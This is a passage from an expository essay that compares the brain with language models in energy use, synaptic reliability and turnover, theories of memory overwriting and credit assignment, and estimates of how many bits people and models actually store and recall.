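10¹⁴ × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 × 10¹²,

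or 3.5 trillion synaptic events per joule. With 10¹⁵ synapses it is 35 trillion. The uncertainty about the firing rate is as large as the uncertainty about the anatomy. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the range would be 0.8 to 8 trillion. Counting only the events in which a synapse releases transmitter would lower it further, by a factor of two if half of them do and four if a quarter do.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain with 170 AI chips from a survey published in 2023, counting one multiplication as equivalent to one synaptic event. Most of the chips performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that calculate with 4- or 8-bit numbers reached or exceeded that figure. He projected that chips could match the brain within about a decade, and those on sale in 2026 should be closer to it than the surveyed chips. But a synaptic event on a branching dendrite may do more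 than one multiplication, in which case the comparison understates the brain's efficiency.

Language models already look efficient by energy per word. A person speaks about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models running on Nvidia chips used less. But the brain is also seeing, balancing and breathing as it speaks, and it is efficient while serving one person, whereas the models' figures depend on *batching*, which means processing many users' requests together. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory whether it serves one user or a hundred. If reading them takes 100 units of energy and each user's token takes one more, the chip uses 101 units per token for a lone user, but only 2 per token for a hundred users.

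### Unreliable synapses and coarse signals

Synapses often fail to pass signals on, which seems wasteful given how much energy signals use. Harris, Jolivet and Attwell calculated the energy use per bit in a 2012 review, quoted in BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse*. In their example, spikes arrive at a synapse four times per second and carry 32 bits per second. If the synapse releases a vesicle for every spike, it passes on all 32 bits, at 20,500 ATP per bit. If it releases one for a quarter of the spikes, it passes on 6.8 bits per second, at about 24,000 ATP per bit. A single release site therefore uses slightly less energy per bit when it is reliable.

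A low release probability saves energy when one axon contacts the same cell at several places. If ten sites all release a vesicle for every spike, the cell receives the same message ten times, and each copy uses energy. If each site releases with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and a spike releases an average of one vesicle instead of ten. Measurements fit this pattern. In BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, the average release probability is about 0.7 for connections with one site, 0.25 to 0.4 for those with four, and about 0.1 for those with around ten. In every group, a spike releases roughly one vesicle on average.

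One study found the opposite, that synapses with a high release probability are more efficient. According to *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, the results disagree because that study counted only the energy used on the sending side of the synapse. The receiving side uses much more.

The strength of a synapse also reflects the energy it uses. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) studied the synapse that carries signals from the eye to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. They stimulated axons in slices of rat brain with spike trains that natural scenes had evoked in the retina, and used a computer to inject current into the receiving cell to imitate a stronger or weaker synapse. At the synapse's natural strength, only 19 percent of incoming spikes produced an outgoing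 one. A stronger synapse could have passed on four times as much information. But the information transmitted per ATP molecule was highest near the natural strength, and it fell by more than half when the synapse was made 12 times stronger. The study covers ten cells at one unusually large type of synapse, so it cannot show that all synapses work this way.

Energy also limits how precisely the brain can read its synapses. Reading a synapse's strength as precisely as its size is set takes 145 to 1,300 signals, depending on its release probability. Those signals release about 70 to 130 vesicles, which would use 12 to 21 million ATP at the per-vesicle rate for rodents. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), a synapse in primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per second. One precise reading would therefore take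 as much energy as the synapse normally uses in about one to two minutes. Although each synapse's strength may hold 4.7 bits, the brain does not have enough energy to read synapses one by one at that precision.

### Vision in underfed mice

An experiment that changed the energy supply also showed the trade-off between energy and precision. For *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) limited the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15 percent less than normal. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity and not immediate hunger.

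In the visual cortex of these mice, the excitatory currents at synapses were 29 percent smaller, and the cells used correspondingly less ATP to reverse them. The neurons still fired as often as before, because they responded more strongly to each unit of current and rested 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the voltage at which they fire. That made random fluctuations more likely to set off a spike. The range of edge angles that a neuron responded to widened by 32 percent, and the mice were worse at telling similar images apart.

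Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, restored the precision. The cells had also reduced the current through each receptor channel without reducing the number of channels in use. Both findings suggest that the mice kept the connection patterns they had learned and used less energy to run them, although the experiment did not test memory. The result may not apply equally to both sexes, because the same laboratory's follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that the cortex responds differently to food shortage in males and females.

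### The cost of changing synapses

Learning uses energy too. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) reviews experiments in which fruit flies learned an association. Flies trained in spaced sessions, which produce a long-term memory, died about 20 percent sooner than untrained flies after their food was removed. In another experiment, flies doubled their sugar intake while forming such a memory. Training in rapid repetitions used less energy but produced a less permanent memory.

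Li and van Rossum then calculated how much energy a single threshold unit might use to learn. Nobody knows how much energy a real synapse needs to change, so they assumed that it is proportional to the size of the change. A simple learning rule corrects the weights after each mistake, and every correction uses energy, even when it partly undoes earlier ones. With 1,000 synapses and 1,900 associations, close to the limit of two associations per synapse, the rule used about 900 times as much energy as moving each weight straight to its final value.

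*Synaptic caching* is a proposed way to save energy during learning. It splits each synapse's strength into a temporary part, which takes little energy to change but fades, and a permanent part. Changes build up in the temporary part, where opposite ones cancel out. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron makes it permanent. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, this saved 80 percent of the energy, on the favourable assumption that temporary changes take no energy to maintain and do not fade. Real synapses do have short-lived and long-lasting forms of change. A related paper, *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, likens the method to batching in machine learning, which combines the corrections from many examples into one update.

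In the same simulations, Li and van Rossum trained networks of different sizes to recognize handwritten digits. Learning took a lot of energy when the network had barely enough units for the task or very many, and the least at an intermediate size. Some spare capacity can therefore save energy by making learning easier.

### Limits on use and limits on number

The brain runs on 20 watts, which directly limits how many signals it can send per second, how precise they can be and how fast its synapses can change. This power limit has a less direct effect on how many synaptic strengths the brain can store, because a synapse can keep its strength while it isn't transmitting signals.

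In Lennie's budget, though, the cortex would use about 85 percent of its normal energy even if no neuron fired. Part of this energy maintains resting voltages, and much of the rest goes to repair. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked different kinds of upkeep in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen each had been using. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats used a lot of oxygen, while making proteins used little. A brain with more synapses would need more membrane and scaffolding, and so more energy, whether or not it used the extra synapses.

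The energy each synapse uses gives a rough idea of how many synapses the body can support. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* found that this energy stayed nearly constant in each species and region examined, while the density of synapses rose and fell with age. If the primate figure holds for adult humans, the energy that Lennie assigns to the neocortex would support 200 to 350 trillion synapses. A quadrillion would need three to five times as much energy. This estimate is only partly independent of anatomical counts, because the energy per synapse was calculated by dividing measured energy use by counted synapses. It also doesn't show how many bits each synapse stores.

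Language models also use only part of what they store at any moment. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, calculates with only about 49 billion of its parameters for each token. At two tokens per word, it performs about 100 billion multiplications with its weights for each word. With neurons firing at 0.7 spikes per second, the brain's 100 trillion synapses receive about 21 trillion signals in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, some 200 times as many. Much of the brain's activity in that time is unrelated to the word.

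## Noisy learning in experiment and theory

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but synapses appear, disappear and change size all the time, partly for reasons unrelated to learning. They also have to store new memories throughout life, with no separate training period. Either fact could leave a brain with much less usable memory than its number of connections suggests.

### Synapses that come and go

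Synapses continually appear, disappear and change size, a process neuroscientists call *synaptic turnover*. They can watch it in a living animal because most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, which a microscope can find again weeks later. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) tracked turnover in mice bred so that a few of their neurons glowed green. They photographed the same dendrites every three days through a tiny lens implanted above the hippocampus.

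Their main difficulty was that spines less than about 0.6 micrometres apart blur into one bright spot, which remains as long as any of them survives, so spines look more permanent than they are. Images of tissue slices from a much sharper microscope showed that 23 percent of the apparent single spines were two spines and 6 percent were three. The team then simulated how different turnover rates would look through the blurrier microscope and searched for the rate that best matched the data from the mice.

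The best-fitting model had no permanent spines and a mean spine lifetime of about 10 days. If spines vanish at a constant rate, the share left after t days is e^(−t/10), or about 5 percent after a month. By contrast, the same analysis of published data from the neocortex showed that about 60 percent of spines were stable over very long periods and the others lasted about 5 days.

The hippocampal turnover rate is less certain than the contrast with the neocortex. Some models in which a minority of spines are permanent also fitted the data, and *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, which used a sharper microscope in live mice over four days, describes the rates as controversial. Rodents need the hippocampus to recall a new experience for only a few weeks, about as long as its spines take to be replaced, so fast turnover may free space there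 for new memories while the neocortex stores lasting ones.

A spine that survives can still change size. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, measured how much of this change depends on the signals a synapse receives. They grew rat cortical neurons in dishes, fluorescently labeled a protein whose amount tracks synapse size, and photographed the synapses at least once an hour for two days. Like Bartol and colleagues, they looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. If signals control size, the two synapses in a pair should grow and shrink together.

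They did so only weakly. The changes in a pair had an average correlation of 0.34, against 0.06 for synapses that different axons made on the same cell. To find the highest correlation their equipment could register, the researchers varied the laser's brightness so that all synapses seemed to change in step, and got 0.78. Dividing by that maximum splits the changes into three parts:

- Signals specific to the pair: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 = 36 percent.
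- Processes that affect the whole cell: 0.06 / 0.78 = 8 percent.
- Changes private to each synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 = 56 percent.

Dvorkin and Ziv round these to 40, 10 and 50 percent. They used the highest correlation they had found for pairs and the lowest for unrelated synapses, so the share they attribute to signals is probably too high. Silencing the network with a toxin reduced the typical range of a synapse's size over two days from 37 to 23 percent of its mean but did not stop the changes. The formation and loss of synapses also seem to depend little on signals. Quinn, Kolar and colleagues reduced or abolished transmitter release from some hippocampal neurons in a dish and found no effect on either (*The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level*, 2019).

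Neurons in a dish have nothing to learn, so the shares may differ in an animal. Dvorkin and Ziv checked this against published electron microscope data from mouse neocortex. In 124 pairs of synapses, the two sizes had a correlation of only 0.23, no higher than in the dish. This is hard to reconcile with the rat hippocampus data used to estimate 4.7 bits per synapse, in which the pairs matched closely, although Dvorkin and Ziv put the average difference in spine volume there at a factor of about two.

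The lower correlation would make a large difference to the brain's storage. If 23 percent of the variation in size reflects the history that a pair shares and the rest is noise, and if both follow a bell-shaped distribution, a synapse's size carries

½ × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.23)) ≈ 0.19 bits

about that history. Over 150 trillion synapses this comes to about 3.5 terabytes, compared with 88 at 4.7 bits each. The estimate is rough, because real synapse sizes are skewed towards large values and measurement error lowers the correlation.

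### How new memories erase old ones

Even synapses that never drifted would lose memories, because new learning changes the connections that store them. Theorists underestimated this problem for years. The Hopfield networks of the 1980s let a connection grow without limit, so new patterns did not erase old ones until the network reached capacity and abruptly lost them all. According to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017), the problem became apparent when Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. A physical connection has a maximum and a minimum strength, and with those limits new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store almost nothing.

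The standard way to study this is to ask how long an *ideal observer*, who can read every synapse perfectly, could still detect one particular memory. This gives an upper bound on the memory's lifetime in a real brain. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, go through the simplest case, in which each of N synapses is a switch that is either strong or weak:

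1. Each new memory assigns every synapse a random value, strong or weak. The synapse takes that value with probability q and otherwise stays as it was.
2. The trace of the memory is therefore proportional to qN at first. Chance agreement between the synapses and the memory fluctuates by about √N, so the signal starts at q√N times the noise.
3. Every later memory overwrites a fraction q of what remains. After t more memories, the signal has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−qt).
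4. The observer loses the memory when signal and noise are equal, at q√N × e^(−qt) = 1. Solving for t gives a lifetime of ln(q√N) / q memories.

Suppose N is 10¹⁴, so √N is 10 million, and q is 0.1. A new memory starts out a million times stronger than the noise, but it fades into the noise after only ln(10⁶) / 0.1, or about 138, more memories are stored. With a hundred times as many synapses, it would last for 161. Adding synapses hardly helps because the lifetime grows only with the logarithm of N.

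Rarer changes protect old memories. The formula gives the longest lifetime, √N/e or 3.7 million memories, when q is e/√N, or about 3 in 10 million. But each memory then changes only 27 million of the 10¹⁴ synapses, so even a new memory is less than three times as strong as the noise and barely detectable.

The information that such synapses hold also grows slowly. Barrett and van Rossum found that, with many two-state synapses, it increases only with the square root of their number, so 10,000 synapses on one neuron hold only ten times as much as 100 do. Dividing the 10,000 into a hundred separate groups of 100 would let them hold ten times as much as they do in one group, provided the brain can send different memories to different groups.

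Synapses could avoid the choice between strong and durable memories if they had some internal memory. In 2005 Stefano Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse is still either strong or weak but can be more or less resistant to change. Strengthening an already strong synapse leaves its strength the same but makes it harder to weaken. A memory's signal then fades roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially. It starts near √N and falls to the noise level after about √N memories, when √N/t = 1. Memories therefore last about as long as they do when synapses rarely change, but new memories are strong.

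Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads to the other beakers. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each beaker responds more slowly than the last. If a long series of changes has filled the later beakers, a single opposite change lowers the first beaker's level only briefly before liquid flows back in.

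In this model the signal fades as 1/√t, about as slowly as possible. If traces faded any more slowly, the accumulated effect of past memories would make the synapse's strength grow without bound. Setting √N/√t = 1 gives a lifetime of N memories, and the exact scaling is N/log N. The synapse doesn't need to be very complicated, because the longest timescale is about 2^(2m+1) memories for m beakers. Ten beakers cover two million memories and twenty cover two trillion.

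The table shows the three cases for 10¹⁴ synapses, with constant factors left out of the last row. The final column assumes one new memory per minute, a rate Benna and Fusi use only for illustration.

| Type of synapse | Lifetime formula | Memories | Time at one per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that changes often (q = 0.1) | ln(q√N) / q | 138 | 2.3 hours |
| Switch that changes as rarely as is useful | √N / e | 3.7 million | 7 years |
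| Row of beakers | N / ln N | 3 trillion | 6 million years |

Overwriting severely limits human memory if real synapses are closer to simple switches, but not if they work like rows of beakers. If they are closer to switches, the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much a person can retain. The models assume random, unrelated memories, and the beaker model loses most of its advantage when strengthening and weakening are out of balance. Benna and Fusi suggest testing the beaker model by strengthening and weakening a single synapse in random order about a thousand times. If they are right, old changes should continue to influence the synapse's strength for a very long time.

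Synapse turnover also limits how long a memory can last. A synapse's slow internal processes disappear when the synapse does, so a hippocampal spine that lasts ten days cannot hold a memory for seven years, however many of these processes it has. Only the long-lived spines of the neocortex could hold a memory that long.

Artificial networks also overwrite their memories if they learn one thing after another. Zenke and Laborieux describe a network that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and so on. It becomes almost perfect at the first pair, but after training on the second, its accuracy on the first falls close to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The network has enough capacity, since it easily learns all ten digits if the images are shown in mixed order. Language models train on mixed text, whereas people encounter facts in whatever order they come up, often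 only once. The brain may do some mixing too, since a leading theory holds that the hippocampus learns quickly and then replays its memories to the slower neocortex.

### Finding which connections to change

To learn from a mistake, a network has to work out which connections to change and in which direction, a problem called *credit assignment*. Backpropagation solves it by calculating a separate error signal for every weight. How synapses solve it is, in Zenke and Laborieux's words, "one of the great open questions of circuit neuroscience", and Hinton says the same.

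A synapse has direct access only to what happens near it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. A chemical that spreads through the tissue could also carry one number to a whole region, such as how well the last attempt went. That is enough for learning by trial and error, in which the network changes every weight slightly at random, keeps the changes if the error falls and reverses them if it rises.

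On average this moves each weight in the same direction as backpropagation, but a single trial is very noisy. Let g₁ be the slope of the error with respect to weight 1 and z₁ the random nudge to that weight, and so on for all N weights. The error changes by

g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_N z_N,

and the rule changes weight 1 in proportion to z₁ times this whole sum. Only the term g₁z₁ says anything about weight 1. The other N − 1 terms are noise, and over all the weights the noise is about √N times as large as the useful part of the change. With 100 weights the useful part is about a tenth of the step, and with a million it is a thousandth. It takes roughly N trials to average the noise down to the size of the signal.

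Trial and error over the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses would take nearly five million years at one trial per second. Nudging the output of each neuron instead takes fewer trials, because a synapse can combine the result for its neuron with the activity of its own input. With 16.3 billion neurons, this would still take about 500 years. A brain that learned this way would have to restrict each task to a small group of cells. Dvorkin and Ziv cite a study suggesting that learning a new movement involves about 4,700 neurons and 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. Trial and error over that many neurons would take about 4,700 trials, or a little over an hour.

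Feedback connections could also carry more detailed error signals, which would put learning in the brain somewhere between trial and error and backpropagation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that every learning rule researchers have proposed for the brain performs at best about as well as backpropagation. This fits the idea that the brain needs more connections than a model to learn the same thing, but the brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of.

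### The best size for a noisy network

Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, asked how extra connections affect a network that learns imperfectly. They trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate a small "teacher" network with fixed random weights. Every student was large enough to imitate the teacher perfectly, so extra connections could not help by making the task possible.

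The student networks followed the slope of the error, with noise added to each step. When the noise came only from the learning rule, larger students learned faster and ended with fewer errors. When each synapse also drifted slightly on its own, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose the extra synapses work side by side with the existing ones, so that their effects add up, and that information about the error arrives every T units of time. In between, the weights move in three ways:

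- A useful move towards lower error, of total length γ₁T.
- A mistaken move of total length γ₂T in an unrelated direction, due to errors in the learning rule and to learning other things.
- A private drift of about γ₃√T at each synapse. Independent drifts add up as squares, so over N synapses their total length is γ₃√(TN).

Let a be the slope of the error with respect to one synapse. For N synapses together the slope is a√N, so the useful move lowers the error by aγ₁T√N. Mistakes and drift are as likely to point downhill as uphill, but the error surface curves upwards like a bowl, so a random move of length L raises the error by ½hL² on average, where h is the average curvature. Learning makes progress only while the gain is larger than the loss:

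aγ₁T√N > ½h(γ₂²T² + γ₃²TN).

Dividing both sides by γ₁T√N gives

a > (h / 2γ₁) × (γ₂²T/√N + γ₃²√N).

The slope a shrinks as the network approaches the right answer, and learning stops when a falls to the value on the right. The smaller that value is, the better the final performance. As N grows, the term for mistakes shrinks, because more synapses give a steeper slope while the mistakes stay the same size. The term for drift grows. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

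N = Tγ₂² / γ₃².

Extra synapses help up to this size and do harm beyond it. If γ₂ is 1.5 and T is 1, the best size is 2,500 synapses when γ₃ is 0.03 and 900 when it is 0.05. Raman and O'Leary's full formulas also include the curvature along the useful move, but give almost the same numbers when mistakes are much larger than useful moves. Their simulations, with hidden layers of 5 to 120 units, agreed with the predicted sizes.

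A weight in a computer does not drift, so γ₃ is zero and the best size is infinite. The limit applies only to brains and other systems with unreliable connections. Its location in a real brain is unknown because nobody has measured the three quantities there. At the best size, though, drift makes up half of the squared movement of the weights. Dvorkin and Ziv's figure of 56 percent for private changes is close to this, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Their neurons had no task, and the ratio depends on the observation time T, since the square of the drift grows with T while the square of the directed changes grows with T².

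Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the learning steps keep the same total length as the network grows. If every step were twice as long, the best size would be four times as large, so a bigger brain could use its extra synapses by changing them faster. The second is that the learning rule stays equally accurate as the network grows. Under trial and error, mistakes grow with √N relative to useful moves, so the term for mistakes no longer shrinks and the advantage of extra synapses disappears.

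N also includes only the synapses that take part in one task. A brain with more synapses than the best number for learning to ride a bicycle can use the rest for other tasks.

### Redundancy as protection

Unlike in the result above, extra synapses can protect a memory against drift if each synapse drifts in proportion to its strength. Suppose one synapse of strength 1 drifts by 10 percent, for an error of 0.1. If 100 synapses of strength 0.01 do the same job and each drifts by 10 percent of its own strength, their errors mostly cancel and the total error is only 0.01. But if each drifts by 0.1 whatever its strength, as Raman and O'Leary assume, the total error is 1.

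Real synapses seem to have both kinds of error. Dvorkin and Ziv report that a model called a Kesten process describes changes in their size well. In this process, a synapse's next size is its present size times a random factor, plus a random amount. Errors from the factor shrink when many small synapses share the work, while errors from the added amount build up. Redundancy should therefore help until the synapses become so small that the added amount dominates.

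Simulations of whole networks also find benefits from size. In *Co-existence of synaptic plasticity and metastable dynamics in a spiking model*, the network's own activity gradually erases what it has learned, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of neurons. In networks of 20,000 neurons, the learned connection strengths hardly changed. *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* reports that networks perform better and tolerate disturbances better as they gain neurons. Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants (2021), in *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage*, argue from model circuits that noise can even make stored memories more reliable, and Dvorkin and Ziv suggest that random changes could let a network try out new arrangements of connections.

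But redundancy reduces storage capacity. Halving an error by averaging takes four times as many synapses and adds one bit of precision, whereas four synapses storing separate things could hold four times as much as one. If the brain used 100 synapses for each independent strength, the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses would give it 1.5 trillion adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro has parameters. Anatomy suggests less redundancy, at least between pairs of cells. If connected pairs throughout the neocortex shared four to eight synapses, as they do in parts of it, 19 to 38 trillion independent connections would remain, still more than the largest models have. Some neurons may also do the same job as others, which counting synapses would miss, and researchers have no good estimate of how common that is.

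## Memory tests and memory disorders

Based on synapse counts, the strengths of the neocortex's connections could hold at most about 88 terabytes. Psychologists have instead tested how much people remember, converted the scores into bits and scaled the result up to a lifetime. All their totals are less than one ten-thousandth of that limit.

### From test scores to bits

In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, made the best-known attempt to estimate the capacity of human memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, a format that reveals even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without having seen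 the material, and the difference between the groups showed how much the first group remembered rather than guessed. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave nearly 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that would come to 2.9 billion bits. Landauer's own estimates, which allowed for forgetting, were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

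Converting a test score into bits takes a model of memory. For pictures, Landauer imagined that memory files each one under a random code of b bits:

1. After n pictures, memory holds n of the 2^b possible codes.
2. In the test, a person sees an old picture beside a new one and picks the old one. The new picture's code matches a stored code by accident with a probability of 1 − e^(−n/2^b).
3. When that happens, both pictures seem familiar. The person guesses, and is wrong half the time.

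*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) has the best data for this calculation. Participants viewed pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then tried to pick the picture they had seen from pairs of one old and one new. When the new picture showed a different kind of object, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time. Since a guess between two pictures is right half the time, an error rate of 8 percent means that accidental matches occurred 16 percent of the time, so 2^b is about 14,300 and b is 13.8 bits.

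On the test's harder pairs, Brady and colleagues found 88 percent accuracy when the new picture showed another object of the same kind, and 87 percent when it showed the same object in another state or pose. By the same logic, each of these distinctions takes about 2 more bits. The total is about 18 bits per picture and 44,500 bits for the session, or 2.2 bits per second, which is close to Landauer's rate.

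These numbers could be too low, because a test measures memory only for the details it covers. The researchers told The Psychologist that they had raised "only the lower bound of what is possible". The numbers could also overstate memory. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes a study in which people recognized 400 photographs of doors with about 85 percent accuracy, but did 20 percent worse when the details around the doors were removed, so much of what they remembered was the surroundings.

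In the largest picture test, Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over several days. The review *Visual memory* reports that they were still more than 90 percent correct a week later, while *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* gives 83 percent for a test of this size. The difference hardly affects the estimate, since the random-code model gives 15.4 bits per picture for the higher score and 14.6 for the lower one. *Visual memory* also reports that people could pick out their classmates' yearbook photographs 50 years after leaving school.

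Landauer's work drew a critique in 1988, and he titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. Every figure in this section is likewise an estimate of how much people remember, and someone who has stored a billion bits may have room for far more.

### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much information an adult must have learned to know English. For each part of the language, they calculated this as the difference between the uncertainty of a learner who knows nothing and that of an adult.

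Grammar requires very little information. A three-word sentence can group its words in two ways, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the main constructions of English, is 697 bits. The sounds of 40,000 words and idioms take about 400,000 bits, or 10 bits per word or idiom.

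Almost all the rest is word meaning. Mollica and Piantadosi treated a word's meaning as a position in a space with 300 dimensions, and estimated that specifying the position takes about 1 bit per dimension. That makes about 300 bits per word and 12 million bits for the vocabulary. The total is 12.5 million bits, so a learner would have to acquire about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years.

The figure for meaning is the weakest, because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of. If children already had all 40,000 concepts and only had to match them to words, they would need 550,000 bits. If each meaning instead had 500 dimensions, with 2 bits for each dimension, they would need 40 million bits, which is only 5 megabytes. The total estimate for language leaves out much that speakers know, such as which words tend to follow one another and how to be polite, but it would have to be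 80 times larger to reach Landauer's figure for everything a person remembers.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured how fast people can take in information and act on it. A good typist copies 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. A memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck, which contains log₂(52!) ≈ 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is about 5 bits per second. Other tasks in their survey, such as reading and recognizing objects, reach 30 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is a rough figure for a range of rates.

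A young adult who had been learning at this rate for 16 hours a day over 18 years would have taken in

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 18 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 470 megabytes. The synaptic ceiling is nearly 200,000 times larger. Zheng and Meister make the same comparison with more generous assumptions. A person who learned at 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Inherited structure could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, the size of the human genome. They set the two together against a ceiling of 50 terabytes, which they get from 10¹⁴ synapses, and find a gap of four orders of magnitude.

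| Estimate | Bits | How many times larger the 88-terabyte ceiling is |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 56 million |
| Landauer's lifetime total | about 1 billion | 700,000 |
| 18 years of waking hours at 10 bits per second | 3.8 billion | 190,000 |
| 100 years without sleep at 10 bits per second | 32 billion | 22,000 |

Zheng and Meister find little evidence for photographic memory, which would exceed the limit if it existed. Their strongest counterexample is a 1970 report of one person who seemed to memorize images of 10,000 random dots in two minutes each, at up to 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports have followed. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter ride. If he placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have stored 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or only 4 bits per second.

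### Skills and perception

Tests like these count only the differences that matter to a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. But the typist still had to learn how hard to press. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure of 10 bits per second for conscious tasks but objected that it leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking. Landauer's tests have a similar gap. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle.

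Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes partly rewired kittens' visual cortex. Natural edges span 180 degrees of orientation, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. If their brains adapted perfectly, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics hold across the whole field of view, so the brain does not need to learn them separately for each location.

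That is a good argument about simple statistics such as the angles of edges. It doesn't extend to knowing how a dog moves, what a friend looks like from behind or how tightly to hold an egg, because no short list of statistics describes those things.

Artificial systems give a rough idea of how much storage such knowledge might need. The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has about 1.5 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the most that Morris and colleagues measured in their models, it could hold 5.4 billion bits. One perceptual skill could therefore need more storage than everything Landauer counted. A hundred skills of that size would need 68 gigabytes, and the brain's ceiling is about 1,300 times larger.

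To fill 88 terabytes in 18 years, a brain would have to permanently store 1.9 million bits every waking second. That is about 2 percent of the maximum one optic nerve can carry, so the brain receives enough raw data. But most of that data is very repetitive, and it is hard to see what a brain would gain by keeping so much of it.

People also retain memory traces they can't report. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that adults forget nearly all of their early childhood, yet the lost episodes still show up in indirect measures, such as faster recognition of blurred images. A person's memory therefore holds more than recall tests measure, though nobody knows how much more.

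### What language models recall

Language models reach much larger totals, and their recall of facts grows in a regular way with size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad subjects with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with online databases and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For the 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the results fitted the formula

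quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation, and 74 to 94 percent among models from the same developer. In the middle part of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, and a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher.

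The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere. On this account, seeing a fact more often strengthens its signal, and adding parameters reduces the interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

Li asked 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. Each level counts for a seventh of the score, or about 14 points, so a model ten times larger answers roughly one more level of questions. There are many times more obscure facts than famous ones, so each level represents a much larger body of knowledge than the last. A score that rises with the logarithm of size is therefore compatible with a constant number of bits stored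 per parameter.

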